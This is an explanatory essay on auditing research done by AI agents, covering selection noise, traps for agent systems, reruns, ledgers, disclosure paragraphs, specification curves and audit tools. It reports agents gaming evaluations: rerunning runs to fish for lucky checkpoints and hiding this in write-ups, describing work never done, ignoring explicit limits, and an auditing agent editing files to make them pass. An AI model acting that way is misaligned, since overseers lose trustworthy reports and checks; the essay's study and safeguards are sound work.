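The final score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline's, even though the model is no better. A lucky score also makes the loop more likely to reject good edits. If the best score so far is 2.5 standard deviations too high, an edit with a real gain of one standard deviation has a 7% chance of beating it. If the loop compared the edit with a well-measured average instead, the chance would be 84%.

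An edit that the agent kept is the result of an optimisation, not a tested hypothesis. Nobody predicted its effect or said what would count against it, and the agent tried it only on top of the edits it had already kept. This may not matter to a team that just wants a faster model, as long as the final version beats the baseline on new seeds. But a team that wants to publish the claim that a particular edit helps has to register that claim and test the model with and without the edit.

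Some agents do measure the noise themselves. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model and gave them a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss, though by much less than changing the seed does. An agent that knows this can detect smaller differences by comparing two recipes on the same seed, though the result may hold only for that seed.

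### Four traps for two older systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that turn a research task into a finished paper. The 2025 tests used models that are now old, so the failure rates may not apply to current agents, but the method should still work on newer systems.

The researchers invented a task that no model could have memorised. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". Because they controlled the rule and the data, they could set a trap for each of four failures:

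| Failure | Trap | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick 4 of 20 datasets that differ in difficulty | Took the first four on the list in 82% of runs | Favoured the easiest group (47% of choices) when it could see the best known scores, but not otherwise (18%) |
| Training on test data | Wrong labels that limit honest test accuracy to 70% or 80% | No leak, but one run beat the limit by using part of the data | No leak, but five of 20 runs beat the limit after the system cut down or replaced the data |
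| Reporting the more flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, one of them lowered by noise | Choice depended mostly on the order in the prompt | Reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs |
| Choosing results by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments | Picked the original favourite in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5% | Picked it in 31.5%, down from 82% |

In several of the runs that beat the accuracy limit, the paper didn't mention that the system had changed the data. A reader would have seen 100% accuracy on a task where a legitimate method could reach at most 80%.

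The fourth trap caught both systems. Each scores several candidate experiments to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues reversed the candidates' test scores and left the training and validation scores alone, so a system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials once it had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A careful person might also distrust a candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test, but would then need fresh data for the final score.

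Luo and colleagues then gave another language model a set of finished projects, half of which had one of the four failures, and asked it to find the faulty ones. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% with the logs and code as well. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, and natural ones may be harder to spot. Even with the logs, the model flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 22% of those it flagged would have a fault. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on an AI review of the text alone.

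### Unpublished questions and excluded reruns

Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the research question of an unpublished paper, and someone who wrote the paper grades the agent's answer. They used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

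One grader, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents proposed directions that impressed the graders, but rejected them after tests on small or synthetic datasets. They also presented underpowered negative results as real findings. A careful ledger would list the rejected directions as inconclusive, so that someone could return to them. The agents never went back to them, although each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

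The agents also ignored explicit limits on exploration time and paper length, so a team can't rely on a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Still, the study covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the answers, and Africa is also a co-author of the study. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the lead researchers acknowledge that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced their work. They also say the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, which is more time than most projects could spend.

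*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. When the models struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them.

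After Epoch excluded the gains from the reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the published method's gain at similar training times. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the models were cheating or confused, but a run record should count every rerun either way, because each was another chance to succeed. Epoch could make the correction because it had the transcripts. Someone who read only Sol's write-up would not have known about the reruns.

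An agent's write-up can also contradict the agent's own records. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 papers following up on work by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with the recorded evidence.

### 936 studies in twelve weeks

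Agents appeared more rigorous in a much larger experiment. Between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss papers. People chose the broad topics and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies. Most of the experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*).

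The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. In some of the agents' groups, it was common to report negative findings as often as positive ones, according to Times Higher Education. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar papers by people, without knowing which was which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of ten:

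| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

But Times Higher Education reports that when reviewers had only the text, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* reports that running the code to check important review comments reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The checks covered only cases with an important comment, so this isn't an error rate for all 936 studies. The reversals still make the rigour scores less reassuring, since a paper can be clear, cautious and detailed while its code has a bug.

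The agents' ledger, which links numbers to the files they came from, is a good model for other projects. But readers can't tell from these links how many other files could have supplied a different number.

### Rejected ideas that come back

Agents also need a record of what a project has already tried, but giving them one is not always enough. Chen, Chen and Vong tested this in October 2026 for *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026). Three open language models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each chose from a fixed list of 40 edits to try to improve an AI agent that operates phone apps. Each loop lasted 30 turns and kept an edit only if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The model could see which recent edits had failed.

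In a preliminary test, the models were shown a mostly random selection of rejected edits and chose one of them in only 5 of 180 cases. In their own loops, they chose a rejected edit in 329 of 924 cases. Depending on the model, between 28% and 63% of valid turns repeated combinations that the loop had already evaluated. One likely reason the models chose rejected edits more often in the loops is that those edits were their own earlier choices. When Chen and colleagues removed the history, the models still tended to choose those edits over the others.

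The wording of the history greatly affected how often the models repeated rejected edits. In a sample of situations from the loops, they chose a rejected edit 30% of the time. Adding a neutral list of the edits' names changed this rate only slightly, but a sentence saying that those edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected reduced it to 9%. Adding "Do not propose any of them" reduced it to 3%, though this last drop narrowly missed the study's registered threshold for significance. A model trained to reason at length repeated a rejected edit in 2 of 40 situations, compared with 18 of 40 for a similar model without that training. The study covered one artificial task and no leading commercial models, so current agents may repeat themselves less.

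A ledger that an agent reads should give each hypothesis's status in words, and the prompt should list the closed hypotheses just before the request for the next idea. A launch script that refuses exact repeats would be safer. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of filter but didn't test it. In their loops, the software returned the stored score for a repeat, so the repeat only wasted a turn. In an experiment that trains a new network each time, a repeat gives a rejected idea another chance to pass by luck.

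The filter has to distinguish between statuses such as "deferred" and "rejected". If the ledger listed the invented project's 17 deferred hypotheses as "rejected", the agent would avoid ideas that nobody had properly tested. Matching names won't catch a hypothesis the agent has reworded, so a person or a second model should compare new entries with old ones.

### Working rules for a small team

An agent that can edit the plan, the test and the log can change the evidence against its own result, even if it is only trying to fix a bug. The team should not give the agent write access to any of the three.

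The agent can draft a registration, but a person should approve it and save it where the agent can read but not change it. The launch script can then compare the registration's hash with a copy of the hash stored elsewhere.

Confirmatory test data belong on a separate machine or account. Bespoke Labs uses this set-up for its benchmarks. Its agents work for 24 hours and can submit as many attempts as they like, seeing a validation score after each one but never the test scores. In a small project, the agent can hand over its final code, and a separate program can run the registered test once. That program should not return even a pass or fail during the search, or the agent could keep submitting useless methods until one passed by luck.

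Logging should be automatic, and the agent should not be able to delete the records. The easiest way to do this is to make one launch script the agent's only route to the GPU and have the script write a record before each run starts. The team can then check the log against the computing bill. If the log lists 500 three-minute runs (25 hours) and the bill is for 31 hours, the team needs to find out what happened in the other six.

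The team should also declare a run budget in advance and have the script enforce it. Reruns, crashes and noise measurements all count towards the budget. A limit for each hypothesis, like the one in POPPER, is useful too, because it would stop the kind of repeated attempts that Epoch found. If the agent needs more runs, a person can approve them, with the time of approval recorded in the log.

The write-up should give the total number of runs, and a script should count them from the log, because agents leave out reruns. For an invented project, it might read: "The agent started 412 of a permitted 500 runs, on 57 hypotheses. Of these runs, 31 crashed and 22 repeated an earlier configuration. Three hypotheses went on to a registered test, and one passed." *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports every run of an agent system, including the five in the main study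 and 13 development runs. In that system, a model from another company also reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

The team should also save the agent's transcript with the log, because it may mention analyses that the agent considered but never ran.

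## Reporting and auditing a finished project

Few readers will open a project's ledger or run records, so the paper has to summarise them. One paragraph is usually enough. It should give the number of hypotheses tested and their statuses, the number of configurations per hypothesis, how the team chose the configuration it reports, which analyses the team registered, every deviation from the plan, and where to find the logs.

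### A disclosure paragraph

For the invented project, the paragraph might read:

> We screened 20 hypotheses on one trained network and planned six settings for each. We have results for 117 of the 120 combinations because we dropped H12 after three settings for lack of time. We started 138 analysis runs, of which 14 were code checks that tested no hypothesis and five repeated finished settings of H15 after we fixed a bug. Three runs crashed, including one code check. We chose H02, H07 and H15 because they had the largest effects in the screen, and on 30 November 2026 we registered one test of each on networks we had not yet trained. H07 (the network needs layer 3 for carrying) is supported, with an average gap of 33.8 points (90% interval 27.6 to 40.0) against a pass threshold of 30. Its six gaps in the screen ranged from 8 to 45 points, and we registered the setting with the largest. H02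 is falsified, H15 is inconclusive, and the other 17 hypotheses are deferred. We deviated from the plans twice. On 1 December, before seeing any result for H15, we replaced 12 duplicate prompts. On 3 December, after seeing that result, we added a second metric, which we report as exploratory. The ledger, plans and run records are in the public repository at commit 9d02b7e.

A reader can now see that one of three registered predictions came true and that the gap for H07 shrank from 45 points to 33.8 on new networks. Shrinkage was to be expected, because H07 had been picked as the best of six.

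### Reporting deviations

Each deviation needs five details: what the plan said, what the team did, the date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen the result by then. The last matters most, because a team that hasn't seen the result can't base the change on it.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, kept a log of this kind for four registered studies of harnesses (the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a language model). In the fourth study they forgot to commit hashes of the exact requests before the first replication call, so they treat all of that study's results as descriptive, even though they had registered it publicly, which is stricter than most teams would be. While auditing their own paper, they also found that one decision rule could be read in two ways, and they give the totals under both readings.

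If the analysis changed, the paper should also give the result of the registered analysis. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out medical information, does this in a table with columns for the registered test, the test as run, and the deviation. The plan for one hypothesis was to average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty answers. The team instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4. In the table, five of the six models pass under the original plan and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). *IatroBench* also discloses a larger problem, which is that 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot, although the plan excluded pilot data.

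A table of deviations should also list the analyses that went to plan. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, writes "none recorded" beside them, so readers can tell an unchanged analysis from one the team forgot to mention.

### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows the results of all the specifications at once. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) describe three steps: listing the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plotting their results, and testing them jointly. They tried this on three findings from two papers, one about discrimination based on distinctively Black names and one about the effect of giving hurricanes female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

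The plot has two panels, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Specification Curve Analysis* explains in its course slides. The upper panel shows the results and the lower one shows the choices behind them, so a vertical slice describes one specification. For H07, a version in table form might look like this, with the results in order of size:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
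| **Gap in points** | 8 | 12 | 27 | 31 | 40 | 45 |
| Layer 3's output replaced by zeros | ● | ● | | | | |
| Replaced by its output for another sum | | | ● | | ● | |
| Replaced by its average | | | | ● | | ● |
| At the last position only | | ● | ● | ● | | |
| At every position | ● | | | | ● | ● |

The reader can start with the top row, where all six gaps are positive, with a median of 29. The setting therefore changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Next, the reader can look for dots that bunch together at one end, as both dots for "zeros" do on the left. Zeros may damage the network so badly that it gets both kinds of sums wrong, which would shrink the gap. The accuracies in the run records would show whether this happened. The dots for position are more scattered, so that choice seems to matter less.

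With six results, this table is enough, as is a sentence giving the range and median if no choice stands out. A plot is worth making for a few dozen specifications or more. Either way, the paper should report how many specifications gave no result, since the curve leaves them out. Mahale noticed in a trial of six cells that some metrics would lose far more specifications than others, and disclosed this before locking the plan.

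The joint test can use shuffled data as the minP adjustment does, with the same limits. The team checks how often the median estimate across all specifications is at least as large on shuffled data as on the real data, and counts the whole curve as a single result.

### Why analysts leave out results

Researchers often leave analyses out of a paper without intending to deceive. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, read a published paper and its analysis scripts from each of nine researchers, mostly in human-computer interaction, and then interviewed the researchers about their papers. They found 52 instances in which someone had tried an analysis and not reported it.

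In 16 instances, the researchers thought the omitted analysis was incorrect, for example because a reviewer had asked for a different method. In another 16, the reasons were social. One researcher left out a Bayesian analysis because colleagues didn't like the approach, another was only the second author and was overruled, and two mentioned the page limit. In five instances, the results were so similar that reporting one seemed enough. In the remaining 15, the researchers reported the results they wanted and dropped the others. Of the five people who were testing hypotheses rather than exploring, four left out results that weren't statistically significant.

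The number of omissions driven by results may be higher than 15. Liu and colleagues couldn't always tell whether someone had judged an analysis incorrect before or after seeing its results, and participants may have withheld information. The sample was also a small group of volunteers, so the study can't show how common each reason is.

The interviews suggest why good intentions aren't enough. Participants often didn't realise that a step involved a choice. The interviewers counted 1,632 ways to combine the reasonable choices in a typical project, and more than 25 million in one project. A standard disclosure paragraph would help with most of the reasons participants gave. It takes up little space, and a junior author can point out that the journal requires it.

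### Publishing negative results

Lan and colleagues mention several places to publish a negative result: a Journal of Interesting Negative Results, the open publishing platform F1000Research, and archives such as arXiv and Figshare. Many negative results are reported less formally. One researcher retested the well-known circuit for indirect object identification with another method, recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and reported this in a comment under a blog post, where few people outside the field would look.

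Lan and colleagues think incentives are the main obstacle. Checking and correcting earlier work takes time and brings little prestige, while deadlines push researchers towards new papers. A negative result can also take more work to write up than a positive one, because the team has to show that its method could have found the effect and that the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

For a small project, the easiest solution is to publish the ledger with the paper and include a sentence on why the team dropped each idea. A separate write-up makes sense if other teams are likely to spend weeks on the same idea. If there is no paper, the team can still put the ledger in an archive, where it will be easier to find and cite than a comment.

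### An audit in six steps

The auditor may be a referee, a colleague, or the team itself before it submits the paper. The first three checks below take the least work and need only the records, while the others need some computing.

| Check | What a failure suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the registration with the paper | The team changed its prediction or metric after seeing the result | The change came first, and the team forgot to mention it |
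| 2. Compare the number of runs with the claims | The team tested other hypotheses or repeated tests until one passed | The extra runs were crashes or checks of the code |
| 3. Look for missing cells in the grid | Someone deleted bad results or stopped at a good one | One option crashed every time |
| 4. Rerun the main result | The code has a bug, or the paper used only part of the data | The hardware or a software library is different |
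| 5. Vary one setting | The team picked the setting that showed the effect | The new setting is a poor one, or the claim never covered it |
| 6. Run a negative control | The method finds effects where there are none | The control still contains some of the signal |

People seldom compare a paper with its registration. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The paper presents a free tool that finds the relevant passages in both documents and uses a language model to judge whether they match. Each judgement comes with exact quotations, so the user can check it. In an invented example of a diabetes trial, the registered outcome is the average change in blood sugar, but the published outcome is the share of patients who got below a threshold. The tool can also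 return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", which is important because an outcome that seems to be missing may be in a supplement. The researchers are still evaluating the tool's accuracy.

**Runs and missing cells.** The pattern of missing cells is more informative than their number. The 2,640 specifications missing from Mahale's grid all used the same search objective, which crashed every time, so they were probably not left out because of their results. If missing cells were scattered across the grid, the auditor should ask for the error messages, even if only a dozen were missing.

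An auditor who reruns an experiment should decide beforehand how close the new result has to be to the published one. Aamir and Bin Adil did this for their own earlier study of when models abandon correct answers. Before starting new experiments, they required two rates from the rerun to fall within the published confidence intervals. One rate was 0.422, within an interval of 0.362 to 0.473, and the other also passed. They reused the original pool of questions. With an equally large set of new questions, a sound result would fall outside its published 95% interval about one time in six, so a single miss is only weak evidence against the original result.

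A rerun does not have to reproduce the original output exactly. When Xu and Chen reran a model on a different GPU, 58% of its answers differed in at least one token, but its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, and all nine verdicts they rechecked stayed the same.

A result can hold up when an experiment is rerun because the rerun repeats the original error. Xu and Chen had a harness that seemed to improve a small model, and the gain held up on new questions. By inspecting the inputs, counting tokens and comparing the model with trivial baselines, they later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question, including in every rerun. They then planted known faults in their software one at a time. Rerunning confirmed the distorted result in 9 of 20 cases, although the experiment's design made that outcome largely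 inevitable in seven of the nine.

The metric is a good setting to vary, since it accounted for more of the disagreement between Mahale's circuits than any other setting. In a hypothetical example from Lan and colleagues, a study of a model that flags urgent medical cases measured how much certain components raised the probability of the word "urgent". Auditors instead measured how much the components favoured "urgent" over "non-urgent", and the effect disappeared for several of them, so the study's main claim failed even though the rest of it was sound. The probability of "urgent" can rise because the model has become less likely to say something irrelevant, in which case the probability of "non-urgent" rises too.

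**Negative controls.** A trivial baseline is often the quickest control. In one of Xu and Chen's tests, an automatic search for better prompts raised a model's accuracy from 20% to 54%, but always giving the most common answer would also have scored 54%.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Xu and Chen tried theirs on seven cases in which they had planted no fault. One check raised an alarm in all seven and two others in four. An auditor who finds a problem should therefore ask the team about it before drawing conclusions. Access to the records helps too, since the AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested did no better than chance when it had only the paper.

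### MechEvalAgent

AI agents can do much of this work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which audits interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects, of which 20 were produced by an AI agent and ten were code repositories by human researchers. The tool compares the plan, code and report, tries to reproduce the results in a fresh session without access to the report, and tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. It then fills in a pass-or-fail checklist.

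Human reviewers found 87 problems in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported another 51 that the reviewers had missed. In one project, the reported score was 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. In another, disabling the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components, so the project failed its own negative control.

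The tool also cleared one project of a reviewer's criticism that it had switched to a different model without giving a reason. The code switched models only if the first one failed to load. But the tool missed an error that a reviewer caught, where a number presented as the summary of a whole task came from a single translation exercise.

The tool had to run the code to match the reviewers closely. The full version matched them on more than 80% of items, while versions that could only read averaged about 45%.

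The figure of 51 probably overstates the tool's advantage. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one looked at each project, for an average of 2.2 hours. A second reviewer might have found some of the 51. The tool examined each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed even once. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as when repeated code counts as redundant. Still, the examples show that the tool found real errors, and it usually took under half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

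An auditing agent also needs supervision. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was auditing to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

### Continuous review and causal assumptions

In a 2026 proposal, Lan and colleagues suggest that review of interpretability research continue after publication, on a public site where people post replications, criticisms and partial results. Each claim would link to the plots and assumptions it depends on, and if one of those turned out to be wrong, the site would warn anyone following the claim. Useful checks would gradually become shared guidelines. The site would need many active users, and the team hasn't recruited them yet.

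Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims, such as "this circuit produces the behaviour". They want papers that make such claims to state in the abstract that the claim is causal, name the strategy for establishing it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they were false. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant circuit elsewhere in the network. The layer-3 test assumes that replacing the layer's output with its average removes the information about carrying and does little other damage. The random disturbance in the plan helps to check this.

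Lin and Liu looked at ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a sample of 30 more papers, but this evidence is much weaker because the people who checked those papers read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.

Both proposals could turn into box-ticking. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste in standard paragraphs, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give "a false sense of rigor." In Lan and colleagues' own demonstration, a language model read a description of a circuit and ticked eight of ten boxes, including those for causal tests and robustness on new data. The model judged only the text, so it would have given the same score to an equally thorough description of experiments that nobody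 had run.

Coakley and colleagues found no general sign that conference checklists sped up improvements in documentation. Bai and colleagues sensibly note that a project that passes their own checklist may still be poor, but one that fails has a specific fault that someone can fix. Reviewers can make empty answers harder to give by asking authors to name the file, run or plot behind every box they tick, and then opening a few of them.
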